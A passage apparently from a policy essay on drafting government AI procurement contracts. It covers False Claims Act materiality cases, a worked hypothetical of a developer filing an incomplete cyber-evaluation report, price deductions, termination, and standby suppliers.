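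A breach alone doesn't violate the act, but a developer risks violating it by sending an invoice that conceals the breach. If a developer delivers a report nine days late and admits the delay, it has broken the contract but hasn't deceived anyone.

The leading case on such omissions is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications and supervision, and a teenage patient had died. The invoices used codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a claim can be fraudulent if it makes specific statements about what the contractor provided but omits a violation of a material requirement, making those statements misleading half-truths. The invoice statement in the invented materiality term gives the agency such a statement.

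The Court also made materiality hard to prove. How a contract labels a requirement is relevant but doesn't settle whether the requirement is material. The Court gave the example of a health provider that had to use American-made staplers. It rejected the idea that failing to disclose foreign staplers would always be fraud just because the government was entitled to withhold payment. It also said that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement isn't material.

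Two later appeals show how much the agency's response can matter. Trinity Industries had changed the design of a highway guardrail part without telling federal regulators. In 2017 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $663 million against the company, largely because the Federal Highway Administration knew about the allegations and kept the part eligible for federal money. That year another appeals court ruled against Triple Canopy, a security company accused of falsifying its guards' marksmanship scores at a base in Iraq. The court counted the government's decision not to renew the company's contract as evidence that the marksmanship requirement was material.

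*Escobar* also gives contracting offices a reason to enforce consistently. If one office withheld payment for a missing model card and five others paid in full, the contractor would cite those five payments to argue that the model card was not material.

Precise duties help most in proving that a statement was false, as a recent cybersecurity settlement shows. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must implement 110 security controls and report a score between −203 and 110. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, but the company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

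Because the rules fixed the controls and the scoring, investigators could compare two numbers and check when the company learned of the difference. But the parties settled, so no court decided whether the score was material to payment. The whistleblower's share shows that the case depended on someone outside the contracting office.

Vague wording doesn't always protect a contractor. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices and argued that a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court held that whether they acted knowingly depended on what they themselves believed. A developer could therefore have acted knowingly if its managers privately thought they had broken an "as appropriate" promise. The government would still have to prove that the claim was false, which is difficult when the developer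 decides what is appropriate.

As Tillipman warns, the act also applies to companies that resell a model, so a small reseller shouldn't certify that the developer ran the cyber test unless the reseller has seen the report.

### A year under the invented contract

Suppose the invented contract runs from January 1 to December 31. The table compares the same failure under the precise terms and under a single aspirational sentence: "The contractor aims to keep the agency informed of significant safety evaluations and will take appropriate action where results warrant it."

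| Date | Event | The officer's file under the precise terms | The officer's file under the aspirational sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Staff start using an updated model | A complete report, delivered May 11, with a top score of 10 | The developer's launch announcement |
| July 1 | The updated model scores 13 in the developer's quarterly cyber test | A notice within 24 hours, then an access log showing a block within 48 hours | Perhaps nothing, since the developer decides what is significant |
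| July 7 | The evaluation report is due | A dated note that nothing arrived | No entry, because no report is due |
| July 16 | A report arrives, giving the top score and an average of 9.8 but not the number of runs | A checklist showing the report nine days late and the list of runs missing | A summary the developer had no duty to send |
| July 19 | The officer replies | A rejection, with a correction due July 26 | An email asking how many runs there were |
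| July 27 | No correction has arrived | A cure notice that expires August 6 | An unanswered email |
| August 5 | The developer responds to the cure notice | A corrected report listing 11 runs, three of which scored 12 or more | No entry, because there was no notice to answer |
| November 1 | The agency decides whether to keep its option open | A record of one late report, corrected after a formal warning | The program manager's impressions |

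The missing number of runs matters. The officer might have believed from the July 16 report that the 13 was a fluke, since the average was well below the threshold. Three high scores in 11 runs make a fluke much less likely.

The contract also has a deduction for late reports, invented for this example. The price falls by 10 percent of the daily contract price for each day that a required evaluation report is missing or incomplete. The daily price is $12 million divided by 365, or $32,877, so the deduction is $3,288 a day. A complete report on July 16 would have meant nine days of deductions, or $29,589. The complete version arrived 29 days late, so the deduction is $95,342. The officer subtracts it from the next payment, or recovers it if the agency has paid in advance.

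The 10 percent has to reflect a real cost. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs got its inspection certificates late but had the eggs ready when the government asked for them. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract's charge for the delay because it was a penalty unrelated to any likely loss. A developer could make the same argument about a late report on a model that nobody was using. In the July case, the agency needs the report to decide how closely to recheck six weeks of work done with the updated model. Before award, the drafter should estimate the daily cost of that rechecking and keep the calculation in the file.

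The developer avoids termination by correcting the report before August 6. If it had ignored the cure notice, the officer could have proved the breach with five documents. A judge might still have asked whether a missing list of runs justified ending a $12 million contract, but the officer's case would have been stronger because the contract labels that list as material and the agency had enforced the requirement from the first missed day.

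Under the aspirational sentence, the agency can still stop using the model and let the option lapse, but it can't deduct anything and never learns about the 11 runs. That information is probably worth more to the agency than the $95,342.

The July invoice could turn the same events into a fraud case. Suppose the developer's cyber risk owner knew that the report left out most of the runs, but the company stated on the invoice that it had reported every run and score. If the government lost only the deduction it should have taken, triple damages would be about $286,000, plus the penalty for the invoice.

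### When the agency can't easily leave

An agency whose staff use the model all day may not want to terminate, even when the officer's file supports it. The overhauled Part 49 partly supports this reluctance, because it lets officers terminate only when doing so is in the government's interest. Before a default termination, an officer must weigh factors including whether other sources exist, how urgent the need is and how important the contractor is to the program (SamSearch, 2026). Part 49 is only guidance for commercial purchases, but officers handling them will face the same questions. The more the agency depends on the developer, the less credible its threat to terminate, and the developer will know this.

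Dependence also weakens a later fraud case, because an agency with no substitute will probably keep paying. In that case, the officer should take the deductions the contract allows, reserve the government's other rights, and record that the agency is continuing only because it has no replacement ready. A court might still side with the developer, but it would know why the agency kept paying.

Graded price reductions are the easiest remedy to use against a supplier the agency needs, because the service continues and the program manager has no reason to object. If the daily deduction rose from 10 to 25 percent after the tenth day, the July delay would have cost $189,041 instead of $95,342. The agency would need evidence that its own costs also rise after ten days, or the higher rate could look like a penalty. Even the higher amount is less than 0.04 percent of annual revenue for a developer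 at the $500 million threshold, so a developer that badly wanted to hide its runs could pay it.

Suspension puts more pressure on the developer, especially once the fee stops, but it also hurts the agency. The drafter can limit the harm to the agency by allowing partial suspension. For example, the agency could switch off the model's ability to run code, which matters most for cyber risk, while staff keep using the model to draft letters. The duty to keep the previous version available for 120 days also helps, although the agency still has the same supplier.

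Of the three, only a second supplier makes the threat of termination believable. The agency could pay another developer a standby fee of, say, 5 percent of the main price, or $600,000 a year, and send it a sample of ordinary work each month. If the agency had to switch, it would already know which tasks the other model does badly. It would also have a recent market price to support a claim for replacement costs.

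This is expensive insurance for a $12 million contract, so several agencies could sensibly share one standby agreement. The standby model needs the same cyber test and nine safeguards before anyone relies on it. The officer should also confirm that it isn't the first developer's model sold under another name. Even two independent developers may reach the cyber threshold within a few months of each other. Both of their newest versions could then be restricted at once, and the agency would have to use an older one.

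For most agencies, the best arrangement is probably automatic deductions for late or incomplete documents, partial suspension for a dangerous version, and a tested alternative for any work that can't stop for a week. Deductions should come first because the officer can apply them without asking the program office to give anything up. If the officer routinely waives them to keep the relationship friendly, the developer can reasonably argue that the agency never cared about the reports.
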